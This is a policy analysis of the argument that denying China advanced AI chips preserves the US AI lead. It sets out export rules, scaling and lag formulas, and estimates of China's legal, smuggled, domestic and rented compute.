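# The compute-gap argument for denying China advanced AI chips

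## What the argument claims and what it depends on

Supporters of the compute-gap argument believe that a shortage of processing power keeps Chinese AI developers behind American ones, and that the United States can therefore best protect its lead by denying China advanced AI chips. They include the AI company Anthropic, members of Congress and researchers at Washington think tanks. The US government has acted on some version of the argument since October 2022, when it first banned the sale of leading AI chips to China. In December 2026 Congress was still considering whether to go further. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee had just backed adding stricter chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

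### Chips, compute and the export rules

An AI chip is a processor that carries out many simple calculations at once, and compute is the processing power that such chips supply. In *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire identifies two properties that determine what a chip is good for. Processing performance is roughly the number of calculations the chip completes per second. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that can move on and off the chip per second, and it depends on the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor.

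Chips differ too much for a simple count to be useful, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), multiples of the peak arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip first shipped in 2022. A chip twice as fast counts as two. The unit is convenient but rather crude. Nvidia's later H200 counts as one because its arithmetic speed is about the same as the H100's, even though its memory is faster. The Ascend 910C, from the Chinese company Huawei, counts as about 0.8, but McGuire reports that researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek put its real performance at 60 per cent of an H100's.

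Developers spend compute on two things. The first is training, the work of producing a model. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) describes how developers first pretrain a model on trillions of words and then improve it in post-training, for instance by teaching it to reason step by step. Training compute also includes the experiments developers run to find better methods. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 6.4 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, on a cluster of 200,000 Nvidia processors.

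Inference means running a finished model, whether for customers or in the developer's own research. The computing power it needs grows with the number of users and with how long a model computes before it answers. Training needs both fast arithmetic and fast memory, but for inference the memory often matters more. A chip can therefore be weak for training and still work well for inference. Nvidia's H20, a degraded version of the H200 for the Chinese market, was an example.

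Export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending listed goods to certain countries or users. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the controls and grants the licences. The US controls now cover three ways Chinese companies could obtain compute.

The most direct route is to buy finished chips. BIS normally refuses licences to send the strongest ones to China. Since January 2026 it has judged applications for the H200 and weaker chips case by case, subject to conditions. One is that a seller may ship to China no more than half as many units of a product as it ships to American users (Federal Register, 2026). BIS's default is still to refuse licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. Nvidia sold some chips under the case-by-case policy but has since stopped (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI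 chip shipments despite US approval*).

A second group of rules covers chip production. Foreign chipmakers, such as Taiwan's TSMC, may not make advanced AI chips for Chinese designers. The United States and its allies also withhold the most advanced chipmaking machines from China, and Washington bars sales of HBM to China as a separate part.

Export controls long did not cover remote access, the renting of chips in a data centre abroad over the network. BIS took the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that such a service was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it will give companies headquartered in China more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the official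 measure of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). That threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, each rated at a little under 16,000 points. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The same rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary sees a heightened risk of diversion, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

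### The case as its supporters make it

The fullest statement of the argument is Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), a policy paper that sets out two scenarios for the AI competition between the United States and China. Anthropic grants that Chinese laboratories have world-class researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but calls each input other than compute "irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". It argues that more compute has produced most of the past gains in capability, and that the advantage compounds because a laboratory with more chips runs more experiments, finds better algorithms sooner, and then has better models to help with the next round of research.

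David Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, told the Senate Banking Committee much the same in June 2026. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) said that talent, capital, energy, data and compute will all help to decide the contest, but that "the decisive factor is likely to be compute", which makes it China's principal chokepoint. McGuire goes further, arguing that the American edge "rests on one foundation", access to computing power, and that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. Egan, a supporter writing for the Center for a New American Security, draws the comparison less starkly and sees the United States as dominant in every layer of the industry, with compute as its most meaningful advantage.

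Egan also argues that compute is the input Washington can withhold, which the others mostly take for granted. Algorithms and data spread quickly and are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects made through a narrow supply chain, and the United States has control or leverage over every critical part of it. Compute could therefore be the right target for policy even if it were only one of several important inputs.

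Anthropic estimates that American models lead by at least several months, a modest margin given the very large gap in chips. It attributes this to Chinese laboratories smuggling chips, renting them abroad, and practising distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic argues that closing those channels could extend the lead to between one and two years, though it wrote before the November rule on remote access. The explanation may be right, but it makes the argument harder to test. The small lead could equally mean that compute matters less than supporters think, and only an estimate of how much Chinese laboratories have gained through these channels can separate the two explanations. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the question, since it sells models in competition with Chinese developers.

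### Five premises

Taken apart, the argument rests on five premises:

1. More compute still buys more capability.
2. The United States has far more compute than China.
3. China cannot soon make up the difference with chips of its own.
4. American controls cause the gap, and Washington can enforce them.
5. A lead in model capability is what counts as winning.

The conclusion depends on all of these premises. If extra compute no longer improves AI much, the gap does China little harm. If the gap is small, there is little to protect, and if Chinese factories can close it quickly, denying China chips causes only a short delay. If something other than the controls causes the gap, tightening them is the wrong way to maintain it. And if the United States' main goal is something other than AI capability, it could keep its lead and still fail to achieve that goal.

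The opening premise depends heavily on the word "still". By McGuire's figures, the compute used in a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. That growth shows what developers were willing to spend, but does not by itself show what the next tenfold increase will bring. Although staying at the frontier takes more compute each year, following it takes less, because the compute needed to reach any fixed level of capability has halved about every eight months, according to research that Egan cites.

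The size of the American advantage depends on whether one includes chips that Chinese companies have smuggled or rent in Malaysia, as well as those they own. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, assuming that Washington first tightens its restrictions. Supporters are most confident that Chinese production will stay low, and McGuire expects Huawei to produce only a few per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. The argument also depends on when transformative AI arrives. Anthropic expects it by 2028, but if it arrives in 2040, the shortage would have to last far longer.

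The premise about controls combines two claims, and the claim about cause is the weaker one. Anthropic itself credits the American lead to the inventiveness of chip companies as well as to policy. It also says that Chinese laboratories lack the revenue and capital to pay for enough compute. McGuire instead attributes the low spending of China's cloud companies chiefly to chip denial, because firms that cannot get chips do not build data centres for them. If Anthropic is right about the lack of money, part of the gap would remain even after the controls ended. Beijing has also restricted supply. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) reported in August that it was admitting H200s only case by case. McGuire had interpreted an earlier Chinese refusal of H20s as a bargaining tactic, while Feith allows that some in Beijing may want to force Chinese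 laboratories to rely on Huawei. Feith also cites a median estimate that 660,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute, which indicates both how poorly the controls have been enforced and how much stricter enforcement might achieve.

Anthropic is more cautious about what counts as winning than its recommended policy might suggest. It names four fronts: the intelligence of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic transition. It ranks intelligence first but calls it "not sufficient", because China could still come out ahead with slightly weaker models if it put them to use faster and sold them more cheaply.

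### Binding, decisive and sufficient

Supporters and critics often argue about different claims because "compute is what matters" can mean three things. It can mean that compute is the binding constraint, the input whose increase would raise output most now because the other inputs are less scarce. It can mean that compute is decisive, so the difference in compute settles who leads. Or it can mean that compute is sufficient, so enough of it secures the lead whatever happens with the other inputs.

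Suppose that every experiment in a laboratory takes ten chips and one researcher for a week, so that

experiments per week = min(chips ÷ 10, researchers).

Suppose each experiment needs 10 chips and one researcher. A laboratory with 200 chips and 50 researchers can run 20 experiments. Chips are its binding constraint, because adding chips would let it run more experiments and adding researchers would not. A rival with 1,000 chips and 60 researchers can run 60. If the first laboratory also had 1,000 chips, it could run 50, still fewer than its rival, so chips do not decide which laboratory is ahead. They would be decisive if the first laboratory had 80 researchers, because the same increase in chips would let it run 80 experiments and overtake the rival. Chips are not sufficient in either case, since a rival with 1,000 chips but only 15 researchers could run just 15 experiments, fewer than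 the first laboratory runs with 200 chips.

Real inputs are less rigid than this, since a better algorithm lets a developer do more with the same chips. Anthropic disputes how much this helps, because it regards algorithmic progress as a multiplier of compute that also takes compute to discover.

Anthropic, Feith and McGuire all cite Chinese executives' complaints about chip shortages, which are evidence that a lack of compute constrains Chinese developers. Feith and McGuire make the stronger claim that compute decides who leads in AI. Anthropic's line about irrelevant inputs implies something different, that compute is necessary, and none of the three claims that it is sufficient. Denying China chips slows its developers if compute is only a constraint, but it determines who leads only if compute is decisive.

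### Who disputes which premise

Critics dispute different parts of the argument. Some doubt that capability follows compute, because they took DeepSeek-R1, an efficient Chinese model from January 2025, as proof that ingenuity can substitute for chips. Egan replies that the trend in efficiency predicts such cheap followers. Both sides agree that the United States has more compute, but they disagree about how much more. McGuire reports that concern about Huawei becoming a serious competitor helped persuade the Trump administration to approve H200 sales. Egan, who favours controls, warns that relying on them too heavily may encourage rival supply chains. Chinese officials and state media call the controls futile, and Anthropic suspects they do so to sway Washington. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, defined winning differently and called conceding the Chinese market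 "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Feith answers that market share in China is the wrong measure, because chips sold there help Chinese companies compete everywhere else.

No single kind of evidence reaches all five premises, and each kind has its own weakness.

| Premise | Evidence that tests it | Main weakness of that evidence |
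|---|---|---|
| More compute still buys more capability | Theory of scaling and research; measured gaps between models | Past trends may not hold; distillation can narrow a gap with little extra compute |
| The US has far more compute | Chip counts; signs of shortage in deployed services | Smuggled and rented chips are hard to count; companies ration services for other reasons too |
| China cannot soon make up the difference | Production forecasts | Results hang on assumptions about factories and memory supply |
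| Controls cause the gap and are enforceable | Episodes when Washington cut or reopened access; developers' own words | Other conditions change at the same time; developers have motives for what they say |
| A capability lead counts as winning | Scenarios | A scenario traces what follows from its assumptions and cannot confirm them |

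## Theory: how a compute advantage becomes a capability lead

A developer with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments to find better methods, and run its finished models more. Any of these can put it ahead of a rival with fewer chips. The size of the lead depends largely on how fast compute and methods improve, and a short formula converts those rates into a rough estimate of the rival's lag in months or years.

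### Larger training runs

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, a token being a word or part of one. Its average error at this task is its loss, and a lower loss generally means a better model. Loss falls along a regular curve as training compute rises, a relation that researchers call a scaling law. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use this version:

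L(C) = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run, and 1.7 is a floor below which more compute cannot reduce the loss. The formula gives a loss of 1.90 for 10²⁴ operations, 1.84 for 10²⁵ and 1.80 for 10²⁶. Each tenfold increase removes 30 per cent of the loss above the floor, so each successive improvement is smaller. If an American developer had 20 times as much compute as a Chinese one and both used the same methods, the American model's loss above the floor would be 37 per cent lower.

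Whether 37 per cent is a lot depends on what the model is for. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, calculate that a developer needs about 90 times as much compute to halve a model's error rate, which sounds like a poor return. But suppose a task has many steps and the model fails at each with probability ε. The longest task it can finish with probability q is then about

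n ≈ −ln q ÷ ε steps,

where ln is the natural logarithm. A model that cuts its error from 2 per cent to 1 per cent rises from 98 to 99 on a test of single steps, which few users would notice. At even odds of success, though, it can now finish tasks of about 69 steps instead of 35. Test scores have a ceiling and task length does not, so the case for chip denial is stronger if what matters is long, independent work.

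Anthropic's claim that compute has produced most past gains is roughly consistent with historical estimates. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite research in which raw compute grew about ten-million-fold over a decade while better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient. Measured in doublings, compute supplied about three fifths of the combined gain. But in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho observes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

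### More experiments

AI developers spend most of their compute on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Experiments take a lot of compute partly because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. Alex Paino, who helped OpenAI train GPT-4.5, described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

A better method works like a delivery of extra chips. If it lets a developer reach the same capability with a third of the compute, each chip does the work of three. Researchers express this as effective compute:

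effective compute = training compute × efficiency

More chips raise the first factor directly. They can also raise the second, through the compounding effect that Anthropic describes.

### More inference

Revenue from inference helps developers buy the next generation of chips. Fogelson and colleagues note that developers can keep growing their compute exponentially only while revenue grows fast enough to justify the expense.

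Inference has also become part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model uses inference compute to attempt many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to good results. A developer can also let a finished model work longer on each question. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson cite a hypothesis that doubling training compute while halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged. Returns diminish here too. Fogelson and colleagues report that extra inference has so far brought sharply smaller gains in the length of task that models can complete.

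If AI systems can do research, developers could use inference to search for better methods, and a developer with more chips could run more artificial researchers. Its research might not speed up in proportion, however. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Trammell argues that even millions of virtual researchers may be limited by how well they can divide their work and combine the results.

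The H100e is a weak measure of this third route. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch's index of inference performance also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The gap between two countries in inference could therefore be larger or smaller than the gap in their H100e totals.

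### From a compute ratio to a lag

Suppose American developers have r times as much compute as Chinese ones, and compute on both sides grows g-fold a year. A Chinese developer reaches today's American level once its own compute has grown r-fold, which takes t years:

g^t = r, so t = ln r ÷ ln g

Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If the compute ratio r is 20, a larger gap than the 11-fold advantage that Anthropic cites, the lag is ln 20 ÷ ln 3.3, or about 2.5 years. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of r, large changes in r have modest effects. Halving r to 10 reduces the lag to 1.9 years.

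That calculation holds methods constant. If better methods also raise efficiency a-fold a year on both sides, the Chinese developer's effective compute grows by g × a each year, and

t = ln r ÷ ln(g × a)

With a = 3, the lag falls to about 1.3 years. The value of a is an assumption, and researchers disagree widely about it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates between about threefold and fourfold a year. One comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what it costs to run models of a given quality.

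More recent estimates tend to be higher. After reviewing the literature for Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho estimated a rate of around tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy", since few developers disclose their training compute and the statistical methods rest on doubtful assumptions. Even so, 10 is a better current guess than 3. At tenfold a year, the lag for r = 20 falls to about 10 months, with a range from 19 months at a rate of 2 to 7 months at a rate of 50.

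*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies risks from advanced AI, gives a still higher figure. It tracks the models that have reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far. This is close to the position of a developer catching up, and it would put the lag at about 7 months.

The lags below, in months, all use g = 3.3.

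| Compute ratio r | No progress in methods (a = 1) | a = 3 | a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 23 | 12 | 8 |
| 20 | 30 | 16 | 10 |

The choice of g matters less. If compute grew only 2.6-fold a year, as in Epoch's latest annual figure, the lag for r = 20 and a = 10 would be 11 months instead of 10.

The lag can shorten while the gap in compute stays the same. Epoch AI points out that when both sides gain equally from a new method, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. The follower reaches the leader's current level sooner, but the leader also advances faster. A lag of 10 months at a = 10 represents the same 20-fold gap in effective compute as a lag of 30 months with no progress in methods. Whether the United States should focus on the lag or the gap depends on what it wants the lead for.

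### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that both sides' compute grows at the same rate, whereas chip denial aims to make the rates unequal. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit arithmetic, a precision common in AI, doubles every 1.43 years. That is about 1.6-fold a year, so 3.3-fold annual growth in total compute comes very roughly from using twice as many chips, each 1.6 times as fast. If China could double its number of chips every year but never obtain faster ones, then with r = 20 at the start and a = 10, its lag would begin at one year and lengthen by about two months every year. This is an extreme case, because Chinese chips do improve. Policy can also abruptly change the performance gap between restricted and unrestricted chips. Del Sozzo and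 colleagues calculate that a recent revision of the US rules narrowed it from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.

New methods may also reach Chinese developers late. With a delay of d years, the lag becomes

t = (ln r + d × ln a) ÷ ln(g × a)

A six-month delay raises the lag for r = 20 and a = 10 from 10 months to 14. Six months is plausible. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, and several companies released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Ho, who describes both cases for Epoch AI, adds that even a developer who understood a rival's method instantly would need perhaps three months to train a new model with it.

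Distillation shrinks the lead because it helps only the follower. Ho guesses, with low confidence, that it can narrow a tenfold compute gap several times over without closing it. If it saved Chinese developers three quarters of the compute they need, an r of 20 would act like an r of 5, and the lag would drop from 10 months to 6. That is fairly close to the lag Epoch AI reports for the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. They have trailed closed models by four months on average since January 2026.

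The formula also treats each country as one developer with one purpose. An American company that uses most of its chips to serve customers has much less computing power for training than its total. A country that divides its chips among many companies may have no single company that can match a rival that concentrates its chips. Talent and data enter the formula only through their effect on a.

### Whether better methods need more compute

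Anthropic's argument assumes that finding better methods takes a lot of compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this by listing 36 pretraining methods used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimating the compute behind the papers that introduced them. The amounts are often tiny. The inventors of the Transformer, the design modern language models rely on, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight processors. xAI used about 16 million times as much to train Grok 4.

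Researchers limited to eight H100s could still have developed about half of the 36 methods. Nine methods were faster ways of doing mathematically identical work, so validating them took almost no computation, although engineers sometimes needed many chips to try them out. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, which probably already have enough hardware for it.

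These figures understate how much computation research takes. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and many of the original authors never tested their methods on large models. The list also excludes post-training and anything that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic kept secret. Among methods that needed substantial computation, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, and if the trends continue, the typical new method in 2028 will take hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. Finding that much hardware would be hard for a university but not for a country with as many smuggled chips as Feith's figure implies, unless its researchers had to try hundreds of ideas at once.

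Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured the benefits of new methods by training small models with older and newer techniques and comparing how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. Most refinements helped only slightly, and about equally at every scale they tested. The main exception was the move to the Transformer from the LSTM, an earlier type of network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the Transformer's advantage grew as training runs got larger.

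Extending those trends to 2023 compute levels, they estimate that efficiency has risen 3,360-fold since 2012. In logarithmic terms, 88 per cent of that gain came from two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the Transformer, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. A developer still training at 10¹⁶ operations would have seen a gain of only about 20-fold.

This matters for the lag because much of what researchers have measured as *a* may be the effect of *g*. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that one method whose advantage grows with compute looks, in the data, like a steady flow of new methods. A Chinese developer already has the Transformer but lacks the scale at which it is most valuable. It reaches that scale only as its compute grows, and the formula already counts that growth in *g*, so *a* should include only gains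 available at a fixed scale. If those gains came as slowly as in the smallest training runs, 20-fold over eleven years or about 1.3-fold a year, the lag for *r* = 20 would be about two years.

That estimate is probably too long. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, or adjustable values, far fewer than a current model. Ho notes that the conclusions depend on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude of compute. The experiments also left out post-training and improvements in data. Ho thinks better data explains a good part of recent progress, and it may also help developers with modest compute.

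The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A small laboratory may well discover the next important method, but once it publishes, the developer with the most chips may gain the most. If the method's advantage shows only in large training runs, the small laboratory may also fail to recognise what it has found. Epoch AI observes that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute. Both companies also had money and talent, so their record does not isolate the effect of chips. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, perhaps provide better evidence. They use far more compute on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can copy much of what the leaders do.

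### Whether efficiency can replace compute

Anthropic calls algorithmic improvements "not a substitute" for compute, but they are a substitute for a developer that wants to reach a fixed level of capability. If the developer becomes ten times more efficient, it needs only a tenth as many chips. It does not catch up, however, with a rival that makes the same improvement. Much of the dispute over efficient Chinese models comes from confusing these two comparisons. The models show that developers can now match earlier capabilities with much less compute, but the leaders could still be as far ahead in effective compute as before.

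Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson nevertheless argue that the gap will eventually stop mattering. They compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with leaders whose investment grows about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. They calculate that the difference in loss grows for a little over three years, then shrinks towards zero as both sides' models approach the same minimum loss, even though the difference in spending keeps growing. If the compute ratio stays constant, the gap in loss narrows from the start, by 30 per cent for every tenfold rise in both sides' effective compute.

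The argument has weak points, some of which its authors acknowledge. Their data on real models is mixed. Models trained with little compute have been catching up with the best models on a knowledge test, but a comparison by model size shows a constant or growing gap. Their reasoning applies most clearly to models that imitate human text. Reinforcement learning can teach skills that no text contains, and the authors are unsure whether models would still converge in that case. The argument also assumes that a developer with little compute benefits fully from new algorithms. The later paper on scale, which the same three researchers co-wrote, gives reason to doubt this.

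In 2026, the three worked with Fogelson and colleagues to prove a more general result. On any measure with an upper limit, a developer whose effective compute grows exponentially, but more slowly than the leader's, will eventually catch up. On measures without a limit, the gap persists unless performance rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Scale-dependent algorithms and trade secrets may delay convergence but do not prevent it, as long as some progress continues to spread.

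They apply this to export controls, which can sustain a lasting gap where performance has no useful ceiling but only cause a delay where it has one. In chess, a cheap phone can now beat any human player, so nobody needs a bigger computer for that purpose, but a stronger engine can still beat the phone. In military terms, a follower's models will eventually be able to help a user reproduce a known software vulnerability, but there is no such ceiling on the number of targets an attacker can hit at once. A very small lead can also matter in competition, as when a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest. The theorem also concerns the long run, and a government worried about the next two years will take little comfort from a gap that will close in fifteen.

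### The falling cost of a given capability

The best-measured part of this debate is how quickly the cost of a fixed capability falls. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that it is falling six times as fast as the cost of computing and four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 needed about 30 cents a question to score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a doctoral-level science test. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

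If the budget needed for a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, a buyer with a twentieth of the leader's budget can reach the same performance about 14 months later. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports a similar lag for the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card, which trail the frontier by a year or less. Denying China chips is therefore a poor way to keep any particular capability from it for long, unless China cannot get the efficient models or the few chips needed to run them.

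The 13-fold figure can't be used for *a* in the lag formula, though, because it measures the cost of running models, while *a* refers to the compute needed to train them. A developer may spend more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run. The figure also reflects cheaper hardware and price competition. *The Price of Progress* tried to remove both effects by looking only at open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices, which left an algorithmic gain of about threefold a year.

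Cheap inference also does not necessarily favour the side with fewer chips. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, treats it as a reason to worry less about open models, because the leading developers' own systems are getting better and also cheaper at any given level of performance. The same applies between countries, because a Chinese company that can serve 13 times as many users with the same chips still faces an American company that can make the same gain with many more chips.

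## Chip counts: how large the gap is now

The United States has roughly five to nine times as much AI compute as China. The estimate depends mainly on how one treats the chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent abroad, and nobody can count those chips well. If methods improve tenfold a year, the lag formula gives a lag only about two months longer for a ratio of nine than for a ratio of five.

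### Adding up China's chips

The most detailed public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in spring 2026. ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria tallied the chips that Chinese companies had obtained by every known route, roughly up to the end of 2025, and reached a total of about 2.8 million H100e.

| Source of compute | Median (H100e) | 90 per cent range | Part of the total |
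|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | 2,842,000 | 1.8 to 4.8 million | 100% |

Zakaria is most confident about legal imports. Nvidia and AMD are listed companies that report their sales. After the first controls, Nvidia designed separate models for the Chinese market, so almost all buyers of those models were Chinese. Chinese buyers bought about 116,000 H800s, each of which counts as one H100 because Nvidia had slowed only its connections to other chips. They bought almost 1.5 million H20s, but these add only 224,000 H100e. The count leaves out the H200s that Beijing has since admitted case by case.

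Huawei supplied more than three quarters of the Chinese-made compute, with about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C. T-Head, Alibaba's chip division, came next with 470,000 chips, equivalent to only 70,500 H100s. The chip counts are fairly reliable because they are based on company reports, but the conversion to H100e is less certain. Zakaria rates a 910C at 77 per cent of an H100. DeepSeek's researchers reported 60 per cent, which would lower Huawei's total by about 110,000 H100e.

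The low and high ends of the range for the total count are almost exactly the sums of the four low figures and the four high figures. The true total would be near either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction, so the range is probably too wide if their errors are unrelated. However, it does not account for routes that Zakaria may have missed or for chips that have burned out.

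### Smuggled chips

Estimates of smuggling have risen as more cases have come to light. In a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk counts each chip as an H100, but some were probably older A100s, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) converts the CNAS figure to 103,000 H100e.

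For 2025, Zakaria ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws each uncertain input at random from a plausible range and records the spread of results. The median was 312,000 H100e, up from 240,000 before news of a single prosecution.

That prosecution concerns the server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with the company, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October. The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

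Epoch AI estimates that servers of that value would hold about 80,000 chips, with the computing power of 141,000 H100s because about half were Nvidia's faster B200. The number that reached China is less clear. The indictment traces only $510 million worth of servers there, all from April and May 2025, but it also alleges that an intermediary company sent China most of the servers it ordered.

Epoch estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled in total through 2025, the figure Feith cited, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It worked from both ends of the trade. On the export side, it listed public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to almost 300,000 H100e. It reduced that figure to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Partly by analogy with tax evasion, Epoch assumed that investigators and journalists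 had found about a quarter of the total, but allowed for a range of 10 to 80 per cent. The result was about 530,000 H100e.

On the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the number of grey-market vendors by the number of chips each sells, using figures from press investigations, and got about 700,000 chips. Combining the two estimates produces a narrower range than either has alone. The narrower range is reasonable only if the estimates' errors are largely independent, but Epoch thinks some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence.

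Supermicro and one other company, Megaspeed, also account for about nine tenths of the list of allegations. Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud provider that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025. Nvidia could find about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may be in China or in a warehouse, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed smuggled none.

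Trade statistics offer a check that does not rely on informants or prosecutors. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e. Some of those servers may have contained no AI chips, but this is only one route through one country, so a total of several hundred thousand is quite believable.

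### Rented chips

Rented chips are the largest item in ChinaTalk's count and the least certain. Zakaria began with data centres abroad that Chinese companies are known to use, above all a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia. Zakaria then added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, and a multiplier for unreported deals.

The range in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* is far wider, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The post starts from the 16 million H100e that American cloud companies own, subtracts what American laboratories rent, and estimates how much of the rest Chinese companies could be using. The top figure is best understood as an upper limit, because it would give China more than half of the world's compute, which is hard to reconcile with any shortage.

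Only the cloud companies know how much compute they rent to Chinese firms. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American ones what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. The US government may not know much more than the public does. In August, nearly four years after the first export controls, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies rent these chips overseas.

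It is also unclear how useful the rented chips are. Zakaria thought that the delay in sending data between China and a foreign data centre would rule out large training runs, but this seems wrong. As one reader objected, almost all training traffic is between chips in the same data centre, and a developer in Beijing mostly has to send instructions and wait for results. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a likelier obstacle. For Washington, the more important difference from owned chips is that the provider can cut off access, which is the aim of the November rule on remote access.

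### Working back from use

In ChinaTalk's companion article *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute Chinese AI companies need for their work.

Corvino estimated that China's inference would take 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Chinese businesses that build AI into their own software account for the largest share, about 50,000, while about 300 million casual users together need only about 1,000. Because demand falls at night and companies keep spare capacity for peaks, Corvino assumed that inference chips are in use 55 per cent of the time, so China needs about 431,000 H100e for inference.

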